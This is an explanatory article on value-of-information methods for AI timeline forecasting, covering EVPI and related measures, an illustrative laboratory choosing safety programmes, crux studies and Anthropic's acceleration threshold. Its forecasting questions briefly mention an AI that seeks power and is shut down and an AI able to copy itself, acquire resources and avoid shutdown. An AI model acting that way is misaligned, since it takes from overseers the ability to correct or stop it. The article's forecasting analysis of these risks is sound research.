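Distinguishing 1.97 from 2.03 is still unimportant, because a wrong choice does little harm when the true value is close to the switching value. In the example of the two safety programmes, the wrong choice loses 80 times the distance between p and 0.5. If the true chance of early arrival were 52%, choosing the steady programme would lose only 1.6. Measurement is most useful when the estimate is close to the switching value but the truth could be far from it. This is true of METR's range, since an acceleration of 1.3 would leave much more time to prepare than one of 3.

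A written threshold is another reason to measure, because a tiny difference in the result can change what the company is supposed to do. At this threshold, Anthropic plans several safeguards, including recording all critical AI development activity and having AI check the records for security threats and worrying behaviour. The policy also recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to adopting those on its own. The value of a better measurement therefore depends partly on how many of these safeguards the company would otherwise delay.

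### When expectations are enough

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". Zinner notes that in a document published the day before, the company did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the document concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the expected course of research.

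Because the policy includes the word "expect," the company has to compare the latest measurement of progress with 2 and also forecast whether the pace will reach 2. Zinner argues that this is useful because benchmark results appear only after the research behind them has been done. A company that waited for a clear trend could respond too late.

Public estimates had been moving towards the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists figures of at least 1.5, then about 1.7, then about 1.9. Extending these three numbers into the future would be risky, because the first is a lower limit and the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data. They are revised measurements of the pace, so they don't show how quickly the pace was rising.

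Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does not supply this information either, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Outsiders know the switching value and Anthropic's conclusion, but they cannot calculate how far the company expects to exceed the threshold or how likely its forecast is to be wrong.

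## How is the value of learning an input calculated?

A switching value shows where a decision changes, but not how much it would be worth to learn which side of that point an input is on. To calculate that, an analyst works out, for each possible finding, how much better the best choice given that finding would be than the choice the decision-maker would have made without it. The value of the information is the average of these gains.

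Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out this approach in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed it in 1966. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) credits Felli and Hazen with proposing it as a sensitivity measure in the late 1990s. An analyst can compare the value of information directly with the cost of a study because it is in the same units as the decision's payoffs, whereas a Sobol index can only rank inputs.

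### Three definitions

Let X stand for all the uncertain inputs, a for an option, and U(a, X) for the payoff of that option. The expected value of perfect information is

EVPI = E[max_a U(a, X)] − max_a E[U(a, X)].

The two terms differ only in when the decision-maker chooses. In the first, they learn X and then pick the best option. In the second, they must pick the option with the best average payoff before learning anything.

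The expected value of partial perfect information is the gain from learning one input, X_i, exactly:

EVPPI_i = E[max_a E[U(a, X) | X_i]] − max_a E[U(a, X)].

The inner average is over the inputs that remain unknown, and the outer average is over the possible values of X_i. For a group of inputs, the group replaces X_i.

The expected value of sample information is the gain from an imperfect study with result Z:

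EVSI = E[max_a E[U(a, X) | Z]] − max_a E[U(a, X)].

None of the three values can be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore a finding. A study of one input can't be worth more than that input's EVPPI, and no study can be worth more than the EVPI. An analyst can therefore start with the EVPI, which is the easiest to calculate, and reject any study that costs more than that.

### What would a better forecast be worth to the laboratory?

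The example of the laboratory with two safety programmes shows how the formulas work. The intensive programme is worth 60 if AI arrives early and 10 if it arrives late, while the steady programme is worth 20 if AI arrives early and 50 if it arrives late. With a 40% chance of early arrival, the laboratory chooses the steady programme, which has an expected value of 38. All figures for the laboratory, here and below, are illustrative.

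With perfect foresight, the laboratory would choose the intensive programme whenever AI was going to arrive early. Its average payoff would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54, so the EVPI is 54 − 38 = 16.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) suggests a more intuitive way to get the same figure. Information has value only if it changes the decision. In this example, it changes the decision only if AI arrives early, when switching programmes gains 40. Early arrival has a 40% probability, so the information is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16.

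Now suppose a study predicts "early" or "late" and is right 80% of the time in either case:

| Prediction | Probability | Chance of early arrival after the prediction | Better programme | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 44% | 73% | Intensive | 46.4 |
| Late | 56% | 14% | Steady | 45.7 |

The average payoff is 46, so the EVSI is 8, half the value of perfect foresight.

A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because its prediction of early arrival would raise the chance of early arrival only from 40% to 50%, the switching value. Above 60%, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.4, so a study that is right 70% of the time is worth 4 and one right 90% of the time is worth 12.

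A second study with the same accuracy and independent errors adds less than the first, raising the value from 8 to only 9.3. If the first prediction was "late", the second cannot change the decision, because a contradictory result only brings the chance back to 40%. If the first was "early", the second changes the decision only if it contradicts the first, which sends the laboratory back to the steady programme. A third study adds more than the second, bringing the total to 11.8, because the laboratory can then follow the majority.

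The EVPI also depends on how close the initial forecast is to the switching value. The EVPI is 20 if the initial chance of early arrival is 50%, but 4 if that chance is 10% or 90%.

### From the date to the inputs

A forecaster cannot study the arrival date directly, but can study the inputs behind it. Suppose the first doubling time d is either fast or slow and the number of doublings n is either few or many. Each value is equally likely, and the two inputs are independent. The chances of early arrival are:

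| | Few doublings | Many doublings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast doubling | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Slow doubling | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Average | 60% | 20% | 40% |

If the chance of early arrival is p, the intensive programme's expected payoff exceeds the steady one's by 80(p − 0.5). Learning that doubling is fast raises p to 0.7, so switching to the intensive programme gains 16. Learning that doubling is slow gains nothing, because the steady programme remains the choice. The two findings are equally likely, so learning d is worth 0.5 × 16 = 8, the same as the study with 80% accuracy.

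If the laboratory learns that few doublings remain, p rises to 0.6 and switching gains 8. This happens half the time, so learning n is worth 4. If the laboratory learns both inputs, it switches only when doubling is fast and few doublings remain. This happens a quarter of the time and gains 40, so learning both is worth 10.

The separate values, 8 and 4, add up to more than 10, the value of learning both inputs, because the inputs partly substitute for each other. Once the laboratory knows d, learning n is worth only 2 more. Adding up the separate values of several inputs could therefore overstate the value of a research plan.

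Learning two inputs together can also be worth more than the sum of their separate values. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 70% when doubling is fast and few doublings remain, and 30% in the other three cases. The average is still 40%. Learning that doubling is fast now raises the chance only to 50%, so learning d alone is worth nothing, and the same is true of n. Learning both is worth 4, because a quarter of the time it reveals the 70% case. An analyst who calculated only the separate values would reject both studies.

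A third input moves the chance of early arrival only between 35% and 45%. It adds to the variance of the forecast, but learning it alone is worth nothing to the laboratory, because the steady programme is better at both ends of the range. If the intensive programme yielded 80 for early arrival instead of 60, and the forecasting model stayed the same, the switching value would be 40% and learning this input would be worth 2.5.

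A test that might give an early warning can be worth more than this third input. Suppose the test has a 5% chance of producing a warning that raises the chance of early arrival to 60%, and otherwise lowers it to about 39%. The test explains 0.9% of the variance in whether AI arrives early, compared with 1.0% for the third input, but it is worth 0.4 with the original payoffs because a warning would change the decision.

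### Inputs that the forecast does not contain

The most valuable input to learn may have no effect on the results of the option the decision-maker currently prefers. Straub and colleagues show this with an invented choice among three systems that protect against an uncertain load, such as a flood. The cheapest system costs €13 million, the middle one €15 million and the strongest €17 million. The middle one has the lowest total of cost and expected damage. The value of learning each input is:

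| Input | Value of learning it | Chance that learning it changes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the cheapest system | €459,000 | 36% |
| Typical size of the load | €336,000 | 37% |
| Strength of the middle system | €81,000 | 7% |
| Cost of a failure | €2,000 | 1% |
| Strength of the strongest system | €0 | 0% |

If the decision-maker buys the middle system, the strength of the cheapest one has no effect on the damage, so its Sobol index for that damage would be zero. Yet learning it is worth the most here, because the cheapest system might turn out to be strong enough to buy instead. Learning the typical load would change the choice slightly more often, but the average gain would be smaller.

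For the laboratory, the equivalent is learning how well the intensive safety programme works. Suppose the programme's payoff for early arrival is equally likely to be 20 or 100, which still averages 60. Learning which is correct would be worth 4, the same as learning n, the number of doublings that remain. A model that predicts only dates doesn't include this payoff, so a sensitivity analysis of its forecast could not show that testing the programme is as useful as studying n.

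Some uncertainty also remains however much anyone studies the inputs. In the three-system example, the EVPI is €2.3 million if it includes knowing the largest future load, which is a matter of chance. Straub and colleagues therefore prefer to calculate the value of a "perfect model", in which every knowable quantity is known and only chance remains. The perfect model is worth only €0.92 million. For the laboratory, learning d and n is worth 10 out of an EVPI of 16. The other 6 depends on other inputs and on events that nobody can foresee, so it may be impossible to obtain.

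### When the value is a share of the variance

Sometimes the decision is simply which number to report. If the penalty is the squared difference between the estimate and the true value Y, the best estimate is the mean, and the expected penalty is the variance. Perfect information would remove the whole penalty, so the EVPI is Var(Y). As *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) shows, dividing the value of learning one input by this variance gives the first-order Sobol index. Therefore

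EVPPI_i = Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | X_i)] = S_i × Var(Y).

In the four-outcome example used for the Sobol indices, learning d is worth 49 and learning n is worth 125, out of a total variance of 182. Because these values are in squared months, an analyst must decide how much a given reduction in variance is worth before comparing them with the cost of a study, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

Other penalties can give very different results. For a plan rather than a report, being late may be worse than being early. Straub and colleagues describe a penalty of this kind, which for a laboratory that plans to be ready in month a would be

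exp(γ(a − T)) − γ(a − T) − 1,

where T is the month in which AI arrives and γ sets how lopsided the penalty is. With γ = 0.1, being ready a year too late costs 2.2 times as much as being ready a year too early. Three penalties applied to the same four outcomes give these illustrative results:

| Penalty | Best estimate or plan, in months | Value of learning d, as a share of EVPI | Value of learning n, as a share of EVPI |
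|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 28 | 27% | 69% |
| Size of the error | Anything from 21 to 29.4 | 0% | 38% |
| Larger when late | 21.5 | 17% | 61% |

When the penalty equals the size of the error, learning d alone is worth nothing. An estimate of 25 months, for example, is among the best available whether d is 3 or 5, so the forecaster has no reason to change it.

The number of doublings ranks first under all three penalties, so a Sobol ranking can be useful even when the penalty is not squared error. Straub and colleagues also considered a version of their example where the decision-maker could choose any strength for the protection system. There too, the Sobol indices ranked the inputs in the same order as their information values, though the percentages were lower. The rankings are more likely to differ when the choice is among a few distinct options, because an input may then vary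 a lot without reaching a switching value.

### Estimating the value from model runs

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is easy to estimate from an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst takes the best option's payoff in each run, averages these payoffs, and subtracts the average payoff of the option that is best on average. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) for one input is harder to estimate because it requires each option's average payoff at every value of that input.

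The traditional method is a nested simulation:

1. Draw a value for the input of interest.
2. Hold it fixed and run the model many times with the other inputs drawn at random. Average the payoff of each option.
3. Record the highest of these averages.
4. Repeat with new values of the input. Average the recorded payoffs and subtract the payoff of the best option without new information.

With 1,000 values and 1,000 runs for each, this takes a million runs. If inputs are correlated, the analyst must also work out how the other inputs are distributed for each fixed value, which can be difficult.

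Using too few runs in the second step makes the estimated value too high. A worse option will sometimes have a higher sample average than the better one by chance, and the third step then records that inflated average. These errors don't cancel out, because the method always keeps the highest average.

For example, suppose an input has no effect on when AI arrives, so learning it is worth nothing to the laboratory. With ten runs for each value of the input, AI will sometimes arrive early in six or more by chance, and the intensive programme will seem better. The nested method would value the input at about 1.9 on average, nearly half the true value of learning n. With 100 runs for each value, the error would fall to about 0.03. Drawing more values of the input while keeping ten runs for each would make the estimate vary less, but it would still average about 1.9.

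Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, avoid the inner simulation by using regression. The analyst runs an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation once and records the inputs and the payoff of every option. With two options, the next step is to calculate the difference between their payoffs in each run and fit a flexible curve to these differences against the input of interest. The height of the curve, ĝ(x), estimates the average advantage of one option over the other when the input equals x. The EVPPI is then approximately

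(1/N) Σ max(0, ĝ(x_j)) − max(0, (1/N) Σ ĝ(x_j)),

where N is the number of runs and x_j is the input's value in run j. For the laboratory, the fitted advantage of the intensive programme would be about 16 when doubling is fast and −32 when it is slow. The first term is therefore 8. The second is zero, because the average advantage is negative, so the formula gives the correct value of 8.

Strong and colleagues tested the method on an invented choice between two drugs, in a model with 19 inputs. They allowed each method 10,000 runs to estimate the value of learning how well the two drugs work, which was really £248 per patient:

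| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nested, 10 values with 1,000 runs each | £233 | £140 |
| Nested, 100 values with 100 runs each | £223 | £49 |
| Nested, 1,000 values with 10 runs each | £352 | £25 |
| Regression | £235 | £16 |

The third row shows the upward bias, with an estimate that has a fairly small standard error but is £104 too high. The nested method needed about 10 million runs to match the accuracy of the regression, which took less than a second.

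The regression needs no new runs of the forecasting model, so the analyst can value any input, or change the payoffs, using the same stored runs. If a forecasting group published its runs, companies and governments could each calculate the value of learning an input for their own decisions. The method also handles correlated inputs without extra work, since the stored runs contain the correlations.

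The curve must be smooth enough to fit. Takeoff models can usually meet this requirement even though their results can change abruptly, because the curve represents an average over all the other inputs, and averaging usually turns a sudden jump into a slope. Fitting is harder when the analyst wants to value several inputs together. Jackson and colleagues needed more than 5,000 runs for groups of inputs in their example, and they recommend trying more than one type of curve.

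The same approach can estimate the EVSI. For each stored run, the analyst simulates the result that the proposed study would produce if that run's inputs were correct, then fits the curve against the simulated results instead of the input itself. To simulate a measurement of the doubling time, for example, the analyst could add a random measurement error to the doubling time in each run. Repeating this with smaller errors would show how much a more precise measurement would be worth.

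### Costs, delays and the number of decisions

Health economists have the most developed practice in this field. *Economic evaluation of surgical insertion of ventilation tubes* credits Karl Claxton with introducing value-of-information methods to health economics, and describes their later use in Britain's Health Technology Assessment Programme. Rothery, Strong and Koffijberg (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, give good-practice guidance on the three measures and on a fourth, the expected net benefit of sampling:

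ENBS = EVSI per decision × number of decisions affected − cost of the study.

In medicine, the number of decisions is usually the number of future patients whose treatment could change. Breeze, Pidd and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*, used this measure to compare 24 possible trials of an online programme that helps people keep weight off. The trials would cost between about £1.5 million and £2.6 million, and differed in length, number of participants and patient group. As in many AI forecasts, experts supplied an important input. Four specialists estimated how much weight regain the programme would prevent.

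All twelve designs for the three largest groups of patients were worth more than they cost over ten years, but none of the designs for the three smallest groups was. A trial cost the same whichever group it covered, so whether it was worthwhile depended heavily on the number of people affected. The best design was also one of the most expensive, with 2,000 participants, two years of follow-up and patients from all the weight-loss services.

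Increasing the size of a study usually has diminishing returns. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections*, a study of stroke treatment, the EVSI rose from €1,697 to €7,549 per person as the proposed trial grew, while perfect information about all inputs was worth €8,959. Even in health economics, many analysts don't calculate the value of a proposed study. The review *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* found no study that reported either the EVSI or the net benefit of sampling.

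Whether a study is worth buying to improve an AI forecast can depend on how many decisions it informs. The study with 80% accuracy is worth 8 to one laboratory, so that laboratory would not pay 30 for it. If five laboratories face the same choice with the same payoffs, the study is worth 40 in total, and they would gain by sharing the cost. But if two of them have to decide before the results arrive, the total falls to 24, which is less than the study costs.

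The standard EVSI formula omits this delay by treating results as available immediately. In *Expected Net Present Value of Sample Information*, Hall, Edlin and colleagues (2012) add to the calculation the time a study takes, the uncertainty about that time, and what happens to patients while they wait. They applied the method to a proposed breast cancer drug trial that could report only after enough patients had relapsed. The trial's value was lower than under the standard formula, and sometimes negative, because some patients would receive the worse treatment during the trial and the results might come too late to be useful.

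Delay reduces a study's value especially when the question is whether AI will arrive early, because waiting uses up the time in which an intensive programme would help. Suppose that waiting for the 80% study lowers the intensive programme's payoff for early arrival from 60 to 45. The laboratory receives that payoff only if AI arrives early and the study predicts it, which has a 32% chance of happening. The delay therefore lowers the study's value by 0.32 × 15 = 4.8, from 8 to 3.2. If waiting lowered the payoff to 35, the study would have no value, because the intensive programme would be no better than the steady one even after a prediction of early arrival.

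## What has information about AI's future been judged to be worth?

Most published estimates of the value of information about AI's future measure how much it would change someone's beliefs, and very few measure how much it would improve a decision. Much of the work on beliefs comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how experts and skilled amateurs predict events.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

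For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named events, usually for three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events whose branches show how the risk changes depending on whether each event happens.

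The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters rated each one in about a minute, and the researchers used these ratings, among other criteria, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating the chance of the event, P(c), and the chance of extinction if it happened, P(U|c). The chance of extinction if the event did not happen can be calculated from these two estimates and the overall chance of extinction, P(U).

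The study's "value of information" is the average change in belief that the answer would cause:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

KL(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The largest possible score belongs to a question that settles whether extinction happens. It equals the entropy of the original belief, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. McCaslin and colleagues report each score as a percentage of this maximum, averaged over respondents. They also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, with four to six answering each question:

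| Event | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI stops many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, a developer shuts down an expensive AI that has sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
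| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high but signs of safety are poor | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned with human aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The highest-scoring one, on whether OpenAI would announce a solution to the problem of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Nine of the 13 tree questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

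The highest scores depend on very few people. One superforecaster's estimates gave the question about voting, travel and money a score of 25% of the maximum. This person thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so half of the total risk they estimated came from cases where it happened. The other seven scores for that question average about 0.5%, compared with 3.55% for all eight. Using the lower average would cut the advantage of the 2030 tree questions from nine-fold to roughly six-fold. No difference between any two individual questions was significant.

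The comparison also favours the tree questions because most of them had already done well in the quick round, which involved some of the same superforecasters. The researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity, and platforms don't usually aim for questions whose answers help predict something else.

The respondents' underlying beliefs were also unstable. When seven of the superforecasters considered combinations of four high-scoring questions several months later, their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%, up from about 0.25%. Two people accounted for the rise, which was proportionally larger than the average increase the superforecasters had expected from all but two events in the main survey.

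The worried experts found distant events more informative. Their scores averaged 5.9% for questions about 2050 to 2070 and 0.63% for questions about 2030. But even a very informative answer can't help someone choose a safety plan now if it arrives in 2070.

### Two camps and an oracle

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The two groups looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. The final forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, by 2100. During the project, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

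The researchers compared the cruxes with an oracle that would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle. They gave two examples of what this means:

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of the risk | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
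| Risk if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Score, from the formula above | 5% | 9% |

The sceptic's question scores higher even though it changes the risk estimate by less than three percentage points, because each score is relative to the person's starting uncertainty.

Questions were also judged by how much their answers would reduce disagreement. One of the best by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

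Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, plausibly because both groups already expected very powerful AI by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The groups disagreed more about what would happen afterwards, so a better timelines model would have done little to settle the argument, though it could still help someone decide how quickly to act.

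### From stated beliefs to market prices

The Institute's later study, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), attributes roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. About half the variation would therefore remain even if the experts agreed completely.

The two crux studies relied on people's predictions of how they would change their minds. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with researchers at the Institute, used market prices instead. Eight language models each wrote one crux for each of 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket. When a crux had an answer, the researchers used the same KL formula to compare the market's average price in the 24 hours before the answer with its average in the 24 hours after.

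The best model scored 0.016 bits, and a baseline that picked dates at random scored 0.007. For a question that starts at 50%, these scores correspond to moves of about 7 and 5 percentage points. The best model's cruxes were therefore only slightly more informative than the news from a random day.

Language models also seem poor at predicting what their own forecasts will depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name cruxes in advance, then ran the same forecasts many times to find the points on which the runs differed. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if shuffled at random. The study tested models on basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions, so the result may not apply to human experts, but it is a reason to check stated cruxes against actual changes of mind.

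### Changes in belief and changes in plan

These scores differ from EVPPI, the average gain from learning one input before a decision, because their calculation includes no options or payoffs. Dai and colleagues mention a special case in which the two agree, where the payoff is a logarithmic score for the accuracy of a reported probability. The forecaster then decides only which number to report, as with Sobol indices and squared error.

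In the illustrative laboratory example, the Institute's measure gives 0.8% of the maximum to the input that could not change the choice of safety programme. It gives a lower score, 0.6%, to the early-warning test, even though that test could change the choice.

One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Evidence that moved the estimated risk from one figure to the other would score highly but would not change the policy this person wanted.

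### Timelines and the best time to spend

Tristan Cook built a model that does include a decision. It extends *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), which calculated how quickly funders should spend their money on reducing AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities across most fields. Spending early buys research before AGI arrives, while waiting lets the money grow.

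Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared short timelines, with a median of 2027, and medium ones, with a median of 2039. He found the best schedule for each and then calculated how well it would do if the other timeline were correct. The payoff is the probability that AGI goes well, discounted for time:

| | Schedule for short timelines | Schedule for medium timelines | Gain from using the right one |
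|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines are correct | 0.213 | 0.178 | 20% |
| Medium timelines are correct | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

In a second version, where a group chooses between building its capacity and using it, the gains were 18% and 45%. The summary of Cook's post gives 40% for switching to short timelines and 20% for switching to medium ones. These figures don't match the payoffs in the table.

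These percentages are gains for a funder who was certain of the wrong timeline and then became certain of the right one. The value of information also depends on how likely that change of mind is. For a funder who gives each timeline a 50% chance, the medium schedule is slightly better, with an expected payoff of 0.175. Learning which timeline is correct would add 0.5 × 0.035 = 0.0175, or 10%. For a funder who is 90% confident in short timelines, learning this would add 0.1 × 0.045 = 0.0045, or about 2%. Both figures are upper limits, because an uncertain funder might do better with a compromise schedule than with either of these two.

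Cook says people who are highly convinced of short timelines have the most to gain from work on timelines. That is true if they are wrong, but they think they probably aren't. He also found that changing one's confidence in a timeline by less than ten percentage points brings little or no gain, and that even a move from 40% to 60% hardly matters.

His inputs are guesses, and the result depends on the model. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% in some cases. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simpler model in which the best spending rate is 5% a year for the first decade if the median wait for AGI is ten years. If the median wait is a century, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years. Timelines matter in both models, but even with very short timelines the simpler one gives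 a rate at the bottom of Cook and Corlouer's range.

Nobody appears to have repeated Cook's calculation with newer timelines. Two related models deal with other decisions and do not estimate the value of information. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* applies timelines to charities outside AI and finds that shorter timelines favour projects that produce benefits quickly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats the date of AGI as a choice rather than a prediction, and finds that for many settings of his model it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

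### Would more AI forecasting be worth its cost?

Critics of further spending on AI forecasts make two theoretical arguments. The first is that returns fall quickly, since a forecaster can learn much of what is known by reading existing work, and another estimate of the same date adds little. The second is that the same plan is often best under most timelines. Cook's results partly support this. He thought funders were spending too slowly even for medium timelines, so they should have sped up whichever timeline was correct. In a follow-up in *Tristan Cook's Shortform*, he allowed for uncertainty in nearly every input and again found the spending rate too low.

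In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have put nearly $100 million into forecasting of all kinds, without demonstrably improving decisions. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* argues more narrowly that even the Institute's cruxes don't help readers improve their own models of the world. It quotes Eli Lifland as saying that AI safety most needs deep research into specific topics. On this view, the money should go to measuring the inputs instead of collecting more opinions about the output.

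Supporters reply that large funders and governments might change their plans, and that their budgets are big enough to justify the cost. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities for AGI and AI catastrophe. A large enough change could have led it to redirect much of its giving.

The Institute's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, says in *Comment on Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that it has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US security officials, but that he can't publish most of the details. His clearest public example is a call for proposals for better AI benchmarks by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Forecasts had suggested that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, and that progress on them would not settle disagreements about AI's effects.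 The funder told the Institute that these forecasts played a role in its decision to issue the call. Rosenberg admits real uncertainty about whether forecasting research will have enough impact in future.

A hypothetical example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a funder is about to spend $1 billion, and switching to a better plan would make the money 20% more effective. A forecast with a 5% chance of causing the switch is worth $10 million, and one with a 0.1% chance is worth $200,000. A forecast's value depends as much on the chance of a switch, which hardly anyone has measured, as on the large budgets that supporters can point to. The Manifold forecaster is sceptical of multiplying small percentages by large sums, because people estimate small percentages badly.

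Forecasts about policies may be more likely to change a plan than forecasts about dates. Rosenberg says that decision-makers often find it most helpful to know how much a particular safeguard would reduce a risk. Such a forecast estimates the benefit of an option, which a timelines model does not do.

Several kinds of evidence could help settle the dispute. Before commissioning a forecast, a funder could write down what it would do after each possible result. If the plan is the same for every result, the forecast has no value for that decision. One participant in the online debate proposed tracking the share of an organisation's spending that forecasts inform, and how much they change it. Researchers could also randomly give forecasts to some grant-makers and not others, then compare the two groups' choices. For confidential cases, an independent reviewer could examine the plans made before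 and after the forecast. The reviewer would also have to judge whether the new plan was better, since a misleading forecast can change a decision.

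## Have sensitivity results changed what forecasters study?

A sensitivity ranking should in principle help forecasters decide what to study next. Rankings have clearly changed how some forecasters build their models, but there is much less evidence that a ranking has led anyone to run a new experiment. Researchers may study an influential input for other reasons, so the best evidence is a forecaster's statement that sensitivity was the reason for a change.

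### Moving away from the time horizon

In a February 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that he built his eight-input model partly because the AI Futures Model is complex and partly because the growth factor has a large effect on the forecast date of the Automated Coder. In an earlier summary of the AI Futures Model, he had listed the growth factor among its biggest uncertainties and asked how the assumptions would look without the time horizon.

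Kwa would have had a reason to look for a measure other than the horizon even if the growth factor had ranked last. In a January 2026 note for METR, he explained that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI automates. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes more human labour. Converting horizons into research speed would require records of how long people spend prompting AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

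AI Futures Project made a similar change in August 2026, when it added uplift and revenue to its model. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it named two weaknesses of the horizon method, the unclear required horizon and the dispute over acceleration. These concern the inputs that ranked third and first, respectively, in its sensitivity analysis. It also said the dispute over acceleration can lead to vastly different predictions, which comes close to giving sensitivity as the reason for the change.

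The ranking alone was probably not enough to make the forecasters switch from METR's horizons to coding uplift. Kwa had reported it by February, but AI Futures Project still relied on the horizons in its April update. Later that month, an internal survey at Anthropic put coding uplift at 4, the geometric mean of employees' answers. The forecasters used that survey to estimate both the level of uplift and its growth, so the switch depended on new data as well as a known weakness.

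### The three-input uplift model

The August update includes a simple model that needs only three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1 means that AI provides no speedup at all. The time until the Automated Coder is

T = D × log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1)),

where U₀ is today's coding uplift, U₁ is the uplift at the milestone, and D is the doubling time of uplift minus one.

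Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from mid-August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys of its employees, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one grew 12-fold, or 3.6 doublings, so it doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model in the surveys, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he respects Eli Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower.

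Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they have always exaggerated uplift minus one by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still correct, but if their exaggeration has grown, the estimate is too short.

METR's survey of 349 technical workers suggests slower growth. The median respondent estimated the uplift in the value of their work at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, which implies a doubling time of 6.9 months. The median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 20 months. Most respondents worked outside the leading AI companies, so their experience may differ from that of Anthropic's staff.

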